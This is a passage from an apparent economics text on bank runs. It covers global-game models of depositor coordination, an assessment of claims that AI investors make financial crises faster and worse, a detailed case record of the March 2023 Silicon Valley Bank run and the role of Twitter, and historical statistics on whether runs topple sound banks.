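Angeletos and Werning (2006), in *Crises and Prices*, set out the standard version of this result. Applied to a bank, the model has many depositors who each decide whether to withdraw, and the bank fails if the share who withdraw exceeds its strength, θ. Withdrawing costs c and pays 1 if the bank fails, so a depositor withdraws when she thinks the chance of failure is above c. She sees a private signal of θ and a public one, each with a normally distributed error. The standard deviation is σx for the private error and σz for the public one.

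The precision of a signal is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. There is one equilibrium for every possible public reading if and only if

public precision / √(private precision) = σx / σz² ≤ √(2π), or about 2.51.

A simple case shows where this number comes from. Let c be ½, let the public reading be ½, and write k for the ratio σx / σz². The bank fails if its strength is below a threshold θ* that solves

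Φ⁻¹(θ*) = k(θ* − ½),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The left side is a curve whose slope is never less than √(2π), and the right side is a straight line with slope k. A line with a slope of up to √(2π) crosses the curve once, at ½. A steeper line crosses it three times.

| Private error (σx) | Public error (σz) | Ratio k | Possible thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
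| 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0.03, 0.50 and 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.50 |

When both errors are 0.25, depositors might use a threshold of 0.97 or one of 0.03. With the higher threshold, a depositor withdraws unless her own reading is above 1.44. With the lower one, she withdraws only if it is below −0.44. At a bank of strength 0.50, the same readings lead nearly everyone to leave under the higher threshold and almost nobody under the lower. As in the original model, the theory doesn't determine which outcome occurs, and a sunspot could determine it.

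Angeletos and Werning explain the result by how well people can predict each other. Depositors who rely on private signals have different information, so none can be sure what the others will do. If they rely on a shared signal, each can work out what the others are likely to think, so they can coordinate on running or staying.

Better information can therefore either remove the single outcome or restore it. From the first row of the table to the second, both readings become two and a half times as accurate, and the single outcome disappears. In the last row only the private reading improves further, and the single outcome returns. Hellwig (2002), in *Public Information, Private Information, and the Multiplicity of Equilibria in Coordination Games*, likewise found that coordination becomes more likely when overall error is small and the public signal is relatively informative.

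A public signal can cause harm even when there is only one equilibrium. In the first row, if the public reading is mistakenly 0.40 instead of 0.50, the threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.66. A bank of strength 0.60 would have survived with the correct reading but now fails, even though depositors allow for the possibility of error. If private readings were almost perfect, depositors would ignore the public one and the threshold would stay at 0.50.

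In markets, more accurate private information tends to make public information more accurate too. Angeletos and Werning let people trade an asset before they decide whether to attack. The more accurate their private information is, the more strongly they trade on it, and the more everyone can learn from the price. In their basic model, sufficiently accurate private information always brings back multiple equilibria, whereas it leads to a single equilibrium when the accuracy of the public signal is fixed. They get similar results when people see roughly how many others are attacking, as depositors do when they see a queue. They mention Argentina in 2001, where the press reported on the forward exchange rate and bank deposits as both worsened throughout the year.

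These results assume that everyone starts with the same opinion. *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013) examines people who start with different opinions and also see a public signal. If they give more weight to their initial opinions, the game can go from having several equilibria to having one.

### When similar information makes a run larger

Information can also overlap without being fully public, as when customers of Silicon Valley Bank read some of the same posts on Twitter in 2023. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) gives an example in which the largest possible run becomes smaller as signals become more correlated.

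Their example has two depositors. Running pays 0. Staying pays θ if the other depositor stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, where θ is 1½, ½ or −½. Each depositor gets a signal that is good, middling or bad. With a good signal she stays whatever the other does, and with a bad one she runs. With a middling signal, she runs if she thinks the other is more likely than not to run. In the largest possible run, every depositor without a good signal runs.

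This example uses invented figures and a simpler kind of game that Basak and colleagues also analyse, in which a depositor's signal is the value of θ that applies to her. Suppose 30% of signals are bad, 30% middling and 40% good. The table shows what a depositor with a middling signal believes about the other depositor.

| How the two signals are related | Other has bad signal | Other has middling signal | Other has good signal | Chance the other runs, if middling depositors run |
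|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| More correlated | 10% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Identical half the time | 15% | 65% | 20% | 80% |

With independent signals, the large run is an equilibrium because a depositor with a middling signal sees a 60% chance that the other will run. In the second row, fewer pairs have one bad signal and one good, more have two bad signals, and the correlation rises from 0 to 0.35. But middling signals now occur more often alongside good ones, so a depositor with a middling signal stays because she thinks the other probably will. Only depositors with bad signals still run, and the expected number of runners in the largest run falls from 1.2 to 0.6.

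The large run is easier to sustain in the third row, where both depositors get the same signal half the time and independent signals otherwise. If a middling signal were worth 0.7 instead of 0.5, a depositor who got one would run only if she thought the other was at least 70% likely to run. She would then never run if the signals were always independent, but she could if they were shared half the time.

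Basak and colleagues call the condition for this "concentration along the diagonal". Whatever signal a depositor gets, she must think another depositor is at least as likely as before to have the same signal, and no more likely to have any particular different signal. The overall frequency of each signal must stay the same. The condition fails in the second row because a depositor with a middling signal thinks another depositor is more likely than before to have a good one. Basak and colleagues prove that in a broad class of coordination games, all existing equilibria in which everyone follows the same rule survive exactly when this condition holds. For runs in which the state of the bank is the same for all depositors and each follows a cutoff, it is enough for their signals to become closer in value.

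Meeting the condition also makes staying safer. If middling depositors stay, the chance that the other depositor runs is 30% with independent signals and 15% in the third row. The largest possible run can therefore grow while the smallest shrinks. A regulator should want depositors' information to be less similar if they expect the worst equilibrium and more similar if they expect the best, but theory alone can't show which to expect.

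The effect also depends on strategic complementarity. In congestion games, where an action becomes less rewarding as more people take it, such as driving on a particular road, Basak and colleagues find that more similar information removes equilibria instead of adding them.

### More accurate AI, common data and speed

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a global game to study markets in which some investors are AI systems. It concludes that AI will make crises faster and more severe, because AI systems have more precise signals, rely on common information and act quickly. The model supports some parts of this conclusion better than others.

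Each investor runs or stays, and a crisis occurs if the share who run reaches θ, the resilience of the financial system. Running pays 0. Staying costs c, and pays b only if there is no crisis. An investor on the borderline considers every share of runners equally likely, so she puts the chance of avoiding a crisis at θ. She is indifferent when bθ = c, so the threshold is c/b. For example, if staying costs 1 and pays 4, a crisis occurs when resilience is below 0.25.

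This threshold does not depend on how accurate the private signals are, but the number of investors who run does. Suppose resilience is 0.20 and errors in the private signals are spread evenly between −0.10 and 0.10. Half of the investors run, causing a crisis. If the errors are only a tenth as large, everyone runs, but the crisis would have happened anyway. Above the threshold, greater accuracy means fewer investors run by mistake. More accurate private signals therefore make behaviour change more abruptly near the threshold without making crises more frequent.

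Whether AI systems would be more accurate in a crisis is also uncertain. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves argue that AI learns from past data, while each financial crisis differs in its details from earlier ones. They expect AI to be least reliable for the decisions with the most serious consequences. If they are right, the benefit of better signals may be absent in a crisis.

The argument about common information is more worrying. Danielsson and Uthemann note that many institutions buy data from the same few vendors, including Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P Global, and may independently adopt the same successful model designs. They call the result a "risk monoculture", a shared view of risk that leads apparently different institutions to similar decisions. They model this by making public signals more precise relative to private ones, and they rely on Hellwig for the conclusion that multiple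 equilibria can follow rather than deriving a condition of their own.

The relative precision of public and private information does not by itself determine how many thresholds there are. In Angeletos and Werning's game, the public and private errors were equal both when there was one threshold and when there were three, and only the overall level of error had changed. If AI improves public and private information by the same proportion, it can still bring back the possibility of a run that the fundamentals do not require. In these models, greater accuracy is reassuring only if it remains private.

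Shared data can also cause trouble by leading investors to make the same mistake. In the mutual fund example, let θ be 0.60 and let readings be wrong by up to 0.05 either way. If the errors are independent, about 22% of the active investors, or six or seven of the 30, read a value below 0.572 and redeem. Investors who stay in the fund still get about 1.15.

Suppose instead that all 30 investors use the same AI model, so they get the same reading, but each treats it as private information. Every reading is as accurate as before. There is a 22% chance that all 30 redeem, and otherwise none of them do. If they redeem, they get 1.00 instead of 1.20, and the 20 investors who never redeem are left with 0.75. The average number of redemptions is the same in both cases, but a shared error affects all 30 investors at once, instead of partly cancelling out across them as independent errors do.

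If the 30 investors know that they share a reading, it becomes a public signal. For any reading between 0.50 and 0.764, it is then possible either that they run or that they stay. At a reading of 0.70, everyone would have stayed in the fund if their readings had small private errors, but with a public signal a run could happen if something led investors to expect one. Whether real AI agents are alike enough for this to matter is an empirical question.

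Danielsson and Uthemann propose that central banks set up lending facilities that start automatically when prices fall by a certain amount. If AI systems know that this will limit the fall, running is no longer profitable in cases where profit required a larger fall. Deposit insurance works the same way, and both depend on investors believing the promise.

Speed is a separate matter. Danielsson and Uthemann assume that an AI system that tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability p. If μ is the share of AI investors, the threshold becomes

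θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ].

With c/b at 0.25 and p at 0.6, a market with only human investors has a crisis when resilience is below 0.15. The threshold rises to 0.20 if half of the investors are AI systems and to 0.25 if all of them are. A market with a resilience of 0.18 therefore survives with human investors but fails once AI systems replace half of them. The threshold rises even without shared data or better signals, because AI systems complete more of the withdrawals they attempt. Anything else that helped investors withdraw, such as a better banking app, would have the same effect.

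Danielsson and Uthemann interpret the result as showing that AI investors have a motive to move first. That motive is plausible, since early sellers usually get better prices, but it isn't part of the game. All investors decide at the same time, and a failed attempt to run earns the same as staying, so speed gives nobody an extra reason to run. The game also doesn't model how long a crisis takes. The prediction that one might unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks therefore rests on their knowledge of markets, including the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated traders withdrew from the market together.

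## Case record: the run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday 10 March 2023, two days after announcing that it had lost money on its bonds. Most of its depositors were technology companies, whose founders and finance staff decided where to keep the cash. On Thursday 9 March, depositors asked to withdraw a quarter of the bank's deposits in eight hours.

Two official reviews supply most of the chronology. The Federal Reserve (2023), the US central bank, published the first on 28 April, and the state regulator, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation, or DFPI (2023), published the second on 8 May. Each agency was judging its own supervision as well as the bank. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised the bank wrote the federal review in under seven weeks, with the benefit of hindsight.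 They did not examine events after 8 March, so the review is more useful for explaining how the bank became fragile than why its depositors left.

### Long bonds and large deposits

The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* links this growth to a boom in venture capital, the money investors put into young companies in return for a stake. The companies deposited the money at the bank. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that the bank then invested a large part of it in long-term securities while interest rates were low.

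Such securities lose market value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields 1.5% a year, and new bonds then start to yield 4%. The old bond will now sell for only about $80. The bank gets its $100 back if it can wait ten years, but it takes a loss if it has to sell sooner to repay depositors.

Interest rates rose quickly from 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* reports that the bank had removed its hedges, contracts that would have limited its losses from higher rates, because its managers were focused on short-run profits and the danger of lower rates. The bank had also failed its own tests of whether it could raise enough cash in a crisis. When its risk measures looked bad, it changed the assumptions behind them instead of fully dealing with the risk. The Federal Reserve called this "a textbook case of mismanagement" and said its own supervisors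 had not acted forcefully enough.

Silicon Valley Bank's other weakness was that about 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022. Public insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each American bank.

A software company treasurer with $10 million in deposits would need accounts at 40 banks to insure all of it. That is hardly practical, but accounts at one or two other banks would let her pay salaries if one bank closed. In a quiet month, opening them would have been an ordinary precaution that alarmed nobody. A treasurer who had not done so by March 2023 faced a harder decision.

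### Wednesday to Sunday

On Wednesday 8 March the bank announced that it had sold a portfolio of bonds at a loss. FindKnowDo's *California Banking Regulators to Improve Supervision after SVB Collapse*, a summary of the DFPI review, puts the loss at $1.8 billion. The bank also announced a plan to raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares, as the National Law Review reports from the same document.

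The new capital would have made the bank safer. But the announcement was also a public signal that the bank needed money.

Suppose that moving the treasurer's $10 million that evening would have cost her company $5,000 in staff time and goodwill, and that uninsured depositors would have lost 10% of their money if the bank failed. Her company would have lost $975,000 in a failure, so she should have moved the money if she thought the chance of failure was above about 0.5%. Few people reading the announcement could have ruled out a chance that high. Her deposit was also only 0.006% of the bank's total, so she could correctly assume that withdrawing it would not bring the bank down. She could reasonably have waited until morning to learn more, but not much longer.

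On Thursday 9 March, tweets mentioning the bank's stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at about 9 a.m. Eastern time, while its share price was falling fast. Tweets using the bank's name followed about two and a half hours later. These times come from an article by the economists Tony Cookson and Christoph Schiller that Flux republished. Within eight hours that day, depositors asked to withdraw about $42 billion of the bank's roughly $166 billion in deposits, according to DFPI.

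By now the treasurer could see the share price falling and other customers talking openly about withdrawing. Even if her opinion of the bonds hadn't changed, she could conclude that the chance of failure was far above 0.5%. She should have withdrawn her money on Thursday if she still could.

The bank's managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve. Together with Thursday's requests, that would have been about 86% of all deposits in two days. The state regulator closed the bank that Friday and handed it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the public insurer. A treasurer who had waited for more information could no longer withdraw her company's money, and she went into the weekend not knowing how she would pay her staff.

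The closest earlier comparison is Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in September 2008. Its depositors withdrew about $17 billion in its last ten days. On the Thursday of the Silicon Valley Bank run, customers asked to withdraw that much every three hours or so, on average.

On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would protect every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. They used a legal exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank Failures* describes how the FDIC set up a temporary "bridge bank" and moved all of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits, insured and uninsured, into it. The inspector general estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion, according to a summary quoted by beSpacific.

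The depositors who stayed at Silicon Valley Bank kept their money. This does not make those who left unreasonable, because on Thursday deposit insurance covered only $250,000 of the treasurer's money. As at Continental Illinois in 1984, the wider guarantee came too late to prevent the run.

### What made the run fast

A few thousand decisions were enough to withdraw much of the bank's deposits. If each depositor who left had held $10 million, 4,200 of them would account for the whole $42 billion, a sum equal to the deposits of 8.4 million households with $5,000 each. Most of the business customers' money was also uninsured.

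These customers knew each other, or at least had investors in common. *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023), a detailed study of the run, describes the start-up community as highly networked, with encouragement from venture capital firms. An investor with stakes in 50 companies can send the same warning to 50 treasurers within minutes. A treasurer who gets the warning also learns that other companies have probably received it, which gives her a second reason to withdraw her company's money. Twitter data cannot show how much of the run spread through phone calls and private chat groups.

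The bank had 17 branches, and its depositors asked to withdraw an average of nearly $1.5 million a second over the eight hours, which was only possible with electronic transfers. In response to the failure, the DFPI said it would require banks to account for the risks of social media and "real-time withdrawals".

Fast transfers existed long before 2023, however. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) cites work by Jonathan Rose, who points out that wire transfers, electronic payments from one bank to another, played a prominent part in the run on Continental Illinois. Washington Mutual's customers could also move money electronically in 2008, but many of them were households with insured savings. The difference in speed may therefore be due as much to who the depositors were as to the technology they used.

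There is some evidence that digital banking also matters. Benmelech, Yang and Zator, cited by Cipriani and colleagues, found that banks with few branches for their size and heavy spending on information technology lost more deposits than others in the first quarter of 2023. These banks may also have attracted a different kind of customer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of digital banking.

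### Did Twitter make it worse?

Patrick McHenry, who chaired the financial services committee of the House of Representatives, called the collapse "the first Twitter fueled bank run". Cookson and colleagues gathered 5.4 million tweets about American banks to examine that idea. Almost 545,000 users posted the tweets between January 2020 and 13 March 2023, and each tweet contained a "cashtag", a dollar sign followed by a bank's ticker.

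The study lacked hourly withdrawal figures, so it used falls in bank share prices to measure the severity of the distress. It ranked banks by how much people had tweeted about them before the run. In the August 2025 revision, banks that ranked high lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run than other banks. The estimate was about 6 points in the first version, from April 2023, and 6.6 in the June 2023 draft. It has shrunk by about a third from its highest value, though the main finding remains.

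In the June 2023 draft, banks that people tweeted about more lost more uninsured deposits during the first quarter, particularly if they relied heavily on such deposits and had large losses on their assets. Lost deposits are more direct evidence of a run than a fall in the share price. But the deposit figures cover a whole quarter, so they cannot show whether the tweets came before the withdrawals.

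Hourly share prices help establish whether tweets came before price falls. Cookson and colleagues found that heavy tweeting about a bank over the previous four hours predicted a further fall in its share price, again mostly at vulnerable banks. They also allowed for earlier price falls, since people tweet about a share because it is dropping. Among banks with high balance-sheet risk, those with the most Twitter activity lost 30% of their value between 6 and 14 March, against 15% for those with little.

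The timing of the tweets about Silicon Valley Bank is harder to interpret. Cookson and colleagues think that investors, who use tickers, alerted depositors, who use the bank's name. This is plausible, but 9 a.m. in New York is 6 a.m. in California, where many of the depositors were, and the second wave began at about 8.30 a.m. Californian time. Some of the delay may have occurred because people there had not yet arrived at work.

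Measuring Twitter exposure in the months before the run avoids mistaking an effect of the run for a cause, since tweets posted on 9 March could have been a result of it. The results were nearly the same with exposure measured as far back as October 2022. The analysis also accounted for each bank's losses and uninsured deposits.

Banks did not receive Twitter attention at random. A bank that people tweet about a lot may have more actively traded shares, or customers who follow the news more closely, and either could make its shares fall further in a crisis even if Twitter did not exist. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they measure.

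*Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) comes closer to an experiment, although it studies slow outflows from 2009 to 2022 rather than a run. It measures how strongly non-core deposits, mainly uninsured and brokered ones, respond when a bank's profits fall. The response was 74% stronger at the third of banks with the most tweets than at the third with the fewest. Core deposits, which are more stable and largely insured, showed no such effect.

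In November 2017 Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet to 280 characters, for reasons unrelated to banking. Tweets about banks that people had rarely discussed then rose by about 38% relative to other banks. These banks' non-core deposits became more than twice as responsive to poor profits. Gam and colleagues found no sign that this response had already been growing in the two quarters before the change. Something else could have affected the rarely discussed banks at the same time, but the result makes it harder to attribute the link between tweets and withdrawals to differences between types of bank.

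In both studies, attention matters more than tone. In their 2025 revision, Cookson and colleagues report that the volume of attention added to the risk of a run, especially when people shared tweets widely, but negative wording did not. Gam and colleagues found that attention had more than three times the effect of negative wording. Both results fit the idea that depositors react to knowing that others are watching the bank, but they also fit the simpler explanation that tweets spread facts about the bank faster. To test the simpler explanation, Gam and colleagues looked separately at banks that already disclosed a lot about their condition. Attention strengthened withdrawals at those banks too, which suggests that the spread of facts is not the whole explanation.

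### Following the money

A fall in a bank's share price is a poor substitute for data on withdrawals. Cipriani and colleagues had access to confidential records of Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's main system for large transfers between banks. Fedwire handles more than 750,000 transfers a day, worth over $4 trillion. Large withdrawals usually go through this system, so they appear in its records.

"Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time" examined the 663 banks that sent at least 30 payments a day on average. It counted a run if a bank's net outflow on any day from 9 to 14 March was more than five standard deviations above normal for that bank, which ordinary day-to-day variation would hardly ever produce. By this measure 22 banks suffered a run, far more than the two that failed. Some of the 22 lost 10% of their assets in a single day.

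The total value of payments out of these banks rose much more than the number of payments, so a small number of very large depositors must have driven the runs. Cipriani and colleagues also checked the Federal Reserve's system for smaller payments, such as household bills and wages, and found almost nothing unusual. This system carries about 60% of such payments and a private one carries the rest, so the researchers could have missed some household withdrawals. Even so, there is little evidence that the runs came from ordinary savers reading Twitter and emptying their accounts on their phones.

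Share prices are an unreliable guide to withdrawals. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20%, only nine had a run, and four of the 22 banks with runs had no publicly traded shares. Part of the extra loss that Cookson and colleagues measured may therefore reflect worried shareholders at banks whose depositors stayed. Their evidence on deposit outflows avoids this problem but is less precise about timing.

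The FDIC's announcement on Friday that Silicon Valley Bank had failed also seems to have mattered more that day than any online discussion. Outflows from the other banks that suffered runs were concentrated in the hours after it. Treasurers elsewhere had just seen that a large bank could fail and leave its uninsured depositors without their money, so they had good reason to reconsider their own banks.

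Monday's runs, on 19 banks, are more surprising because the government had already announced its guarantee. The withdrawals came throughout the day, so depositors had not simply scheduled them over the weekend. But the guarantee covered only Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. A treasurer with $10 million at a third bank could hope for the same treatment but had not been promised it. Moving the money to a very large bank was easy, and it was reasonable even if she thought her own bank was sound.

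On Monday the largest banks, where much of the withdrawn money went, reduced their payments to the banks suffering runs but not to other banks. They could see from their own incoming payments which banks were losing money. Holding payments back protected them if one of those banks failed, but it left that bank with less cash.

Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits concentrated among a few depositors were more likely to have a run. But many banks that looked worse on these measures had no run, so the balance sheet cannot have been the only cause. Having publicly traded shares also strongly predicted a run. Cipriani and colleagues take this as a sign that public signals helped depositors coordinate, because everyone can watch a share price fall. Publicly traded banks also tend to attract more news and tweets, and the payment records do not identify the customers or show what they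 had read.

The payments data therefore narrow the claim about social media more than they refute it. A few large depositors may well have learned from Twitter that other large depositors were worried, which would not have required many people. But they could also have learned this from share prices, official announcements or private messages.

The banks that survived did so by borrowing. Cipriani and colleagues found that all the banks with runs borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which are government-backed lenders, and some also borrowed from the Federal Reserve, which had just set up a new lending programme. Most borrowed more than they had lost in deposits. They did not sell their securities, which would have meant taking losses. Silicon Valley Bank had sold bonds before the run and had no workable plan for raising cash in a crisis. By the end of June the average survivor had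 regained its lost deposits relative to other banks, but it had to pay much higher interest rates. According to the June 2026 revision of the study, insured deposits eventually replaced the lost uninsured ones.

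## Statistical record: how often runs break sound banks

Silicon Valley Bank had lost a great deal on its bonds before its depositors left. If most banks that suffer runs have already taken such losses, then runs mainly expose earlier damage, and panic runs may be very rare. Economists have tested this against records of American banks going back to the 1860s and found that failed banks nearly always had bad assets. This doesn't settle the question, because a panic is also most likely to bring down a bank with bad assets.

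### Panics and recessions

Gorton (1988), in *Banking Panics and Business Cycles*, found that a banking panic occurred in the United States whenever a leading indicator of recession reached a certain level. He studied the years from 1865 to 1914, before federal deposit insurance and almost entirely before the country had a central bank. Depositors seem to have been reacting to news that made banks in general look riskier, rather than to random events.

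This result is evidence against the idea that runs start at random, but it doesn't show that the banks were insolvent. Signs of a recession are bad news about a bank's borrowers, but because they are public, depositors can also use them to guess what other depositors will do. Gorton also found that the panics of the 1930s did not follow the earlier pattern.

Calomiris and Mason (2003), in *Fundamentals, Panics, and Bank Distress During the Depression*, studied those later panics using data on Federal Reserve member banks. As their working paper *Causes of U.S. Bank Distress During the Depression* explains, they modelled how long each bank survived, given its own condition and the state of the local and national economy. They checked whether more banks failed during the supposed panics than the model predicted.

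Runs mostly did not break sound banks during the Depression. In the first two banking crises that Friedman and Schwartz identified, Calomiris and Mason found no unexplained rise in the risk of failure. In the third, any rise was small overall, but in early 1933 the risk rose far more than their model could explain. Panic is one possible reason, although a model can also miss losses that do not appear in its data.

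### What failed banks looked like

*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers most American commercial banks from 1863 to 2024. The June 2025 version includes about 37,000 banks, of which 5,120 failed. For the period before deposit insurance, it includes only national banks, which held federal charters.

Troubled banks' losses usually grew over several years, often after rapid lending, and the banks replaced ordinary deposits with more expensive funding. A bank among the worst 5% on both losses and funding had a 27% chance of failing within three years. The average bank's chance was 2.5% before deposit insurance and about 1% in the modern period.

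Correia and colleagues measured how well banks' published accounts and general economic conditions could predict failure a year ahead. Given one bank that is about to fail and one that is not, their statistical model would rate the failing bank as riskier 86% of the time in the period before deposit insurance and 95% of the time in the modern period. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Runs were common before deposit insurance. Deposits then fell by an average of 14% between a bank's last accounts and its failure, compared with less than 3% since 1993. Yet failures that followed a large outflow were about as predictable as the others. If runs had struck healthy banks at random, those failures should have been much harder to predict.

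Still, even good predictions leave a lot unexplained when failures are rare. Among 1,000 national banks in the older period, about eight failed in a typical year. If the model's threshold is set so that it wrongly flags 10% of the surviving banks, it catches about five of the eight failures but also flags 99 banks that did not fail that year. Only about one in 20 flagged banks therefore failed. Beliefs may partly explain why those banks failed and the others survived, but so may luck or poor accounting.

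### What the receivers collected

When a national bank failed, the government appointed a receiver to collect on its assets and pay its creditors. Before deposit insurance, receivers collected an average of 52% of the assets' book value. Suppose a failed bank owed its depositors $80 for every $100 of assets on its books, and the receiver collected $52. If the bank was solvent before it failed, those assets were worth at least $80, so the failure itself must have destroyed at least 35% of their value.

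Correia and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate what share of failures could have been due to runs on solvent banks. The share was below 8% if failure destroyed no value, and 22% if it destroyed 20%. Of the 2,887 national banks that failed before 1935, that would be at most about 230 in the first case and 635 in the second.

They regard both assumptions as extreme. Depositors often waited several years for their money, so receivers did not have to sell everything at once. The 20% figure can therefore reasonably be lower than the 30% discount on the hurried loan sale in the example of the small local bank. If failure destroyed more than 20%, for example because nobody else knew the borrowers as well, panics could account for more than 22% of failures.

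Government examiners at the time blamed runs and cash shortages for less than 2% of the failures they classified. However, they left out 1932 and 1933, which include the months when Calomiris and Mason found the large unexplained rise in risk. Correia and colleagues also found that more banks failed in the worst years of the Depression than their model predicted, so the case that panic caused failures is strongest for those years.

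Correia and colleagues also find that in the year before they failed, nearly half of failing banks already had a predicted chance of failure above 20% over the next three years. Since depositors lost an average of 34% when a bank failed, many should have withdrawn their money sooner or demanded much higher interest. The researchers suggest that depositors were often inattentive and that runs therefore came later than theory predicts.

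### Runs that banks survived

Studying only failed banks leaves out every bank that survived a run. To find the survivors, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used AI language models to search 372 million newspaper articles and identified 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. The bank survived in 2,074 of these runs and failed in the other 1,910. Newspapers sometimes missed runs, especially on small banks, but the method found about 95% of the events at national banks that appeared in four independent lists.

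Runs were more common at weak banks, but strong banks had them too. A run on one bank raised the chance of a run on another in the same city by about 3.5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of about 0.4% a year. The table shows, for each kind of trouble, how often a statistical model would rate a bank about to have it as riskier than a bank that was not.

| What happens in the next year | Using the bank's accounts | Adding local and national conditions |
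|---|---|---|
| A run that the bank survives | 62% | 76% |
| A run that ends in failure | 84% | 88% |
| Any failure | 87% | 90% |

Bad economic news helps explain runs that banks survived, while a bank's own condition matters more for runs that ended in failure. Among the weakest tenth of banks, 59% of those that had a run failed, while banks in the strongest tenth seldom failed after a run.

Correia and colleagues also found 53 runs on national banks that newspapers attributed to false information or confusion. These are the closest real equivalent of the run in Diamond and Dybvig's model. About 11% of them, or roughly six, ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent. This is the most direct evidence that a rumour alone does not often destroy a healthy bank, although 53 cases are not many.

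Some surviving banks stopped runs with money from their owners or loans from other banks. In 639 of the runs that did not end in failure, the bank closed temporarily and reopened, often after an examination showed it was solvent. Diamond and Dybvig's model does not allow for such cases, because a patient depositor has no reason to run unless she expects the bank to fail.

Banks that survived a run still lost deposits and cut lending. On average, deposits and loans each shrank by about 7% of the bank's earlier assets, and the effect lasted more than four years. At strong banks, the effect was small and statistically uncertain. Local manufacturing fell by about 5% after runs on weak banks, but not after runs on strong ones.

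### Why both explanations fit

The dispute is about banks that are weak but not insolvent. Correia and colleagues use a simple model of these banks, which can be applied to the small local bank with $20,000 in cash, $90,000 in loans and $100,000 in deposits. If its depositors wait, the bank can pay them all as long as borrowers repay at least $80,000, or 89% of the loans. But failure would cost the bank 30% of its loans' value, so a full run can destroy it even if every loan is good.

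Now suppose the bank can close for a few weeks to have its books examined, which costs 5% of the value of its loans. It can then reopen if borrowers will repay at least about $84,200, or 94% of the loans.

| Share of loans that borrowers will repay | If depositors wait | Full run, with no way to close temporarily | Full run, with a temporary closure and examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | cannot pay everyone | fails | fails |
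| 91% | pays everyone | fails | fails |
| 97% | pays everyone | fails | reopens |
| 100% | pays everyone | fails | reopens |

If banks can close temporarily, a run can destroy a solvent bank only when between 6% and 11% of its loans are bad. A run on the bank in the second row is a panic run, but an examiner who went through its books afterwards would find that nearly a tenth of its loans were bad and would probably blame them for the failure. The bank would also look weak in a statistical study.

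In this middle range, weak fundamentals make a run possible, and depositors' beliefs determine whether it happens. In a global game, the fundamentals also shape those beliefs, so panics also follow bad news. The statistics are therefore strong evidence against random runs on healthy banks, but much weaker evidence against panics at weak ones.

The two explanations are hard to separate for several other reasons. Nobody can observe what a failed bank's loans would have been worth if it had stayed open. Before deposit insurance, heavy use of expensive funding was the better of the two main predictors of failure, but banks may have used it partly because depositors had already begun to leave. Since then, insurance and emergency lending have probably prevented many panic runs, so the failures that still occur are more likely to involve bad assets.

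### Hidden losses in 2023

By early 2023 many American banks had large losses that their published accounts did not fully show. Jiang, Matvos and colleagues (2023), in *Monetary Tightening and U.S. Bank Fragility in 2023*, recalculated the value of the banks' assets at market prices after the rise in interest rates. A later version of the study put the average decline at 10%, or about $2 trillion in total.

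They then asked what would happen if half of all uninsured depositors withdrew. In the March 2023 version, almost 190 banks were at risk of being unable to pay even their insured depositors in full, potentially affecting up to $300 billion of insured deposits. If the withdrawals forced banks to sell assets even slightly below market price, substantially more banks were at risk.

The figure of 190 measures how many banks were vulnerable to a large withdrawal, not how likely such a withdrawal was. Cipriani and colleagues identified runs on only 22 banks. Jiang and colleagues argue that many more would have been at risk of a self-fulfilling run without government intervention. That is plausible, but nobody can check how many would have failed, because the government did intervene.

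By one estimate, Silicon Valley Bank was already insolvent at market prices before the run. Amit Seru, who co-wrote the study, estimated in a presentation that higher interest rates had cost the bank about $21 billion, which was about $6 billion more than its owners' capital of about $15 billion.

But the bonds would have paid back in full if the bank could have held them to the end. Whether it could afford to hold them depended on the interest it had to pay depositors in the meantime. If depositors had left $185 billion in the bank at two percentage points below the market rate, the bank would have saved $3.7 billion a year, enough to cover the shortfall in less than two years, but it lost that saving when they withdrew their money.

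In the model of Jiang and colleagues, a self-fulfilling run can happen even at a bank that can sell all its assets at the full market price, because the bank is solvent only if its depositors stay and accept low interest. The case for calling Silicon Valley Bank solvent is therefore weak, since it relies on uninsured business customers keeping large sums at low interest in a bank with known losses.

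### Who ran and who stayed

Records of individual depositors can show whether the people who ran knew something about the bank. Iyer and Puri (2012), in *Understanding Bank Runs*, studied a run on a solvent bank in India. They had minute-by-minute withdrawal data, according to NBER's summary (2008). Uninsured depositors were the most likely to run. Insurance only partly deterred depositors from running, as at Hartford Federal.

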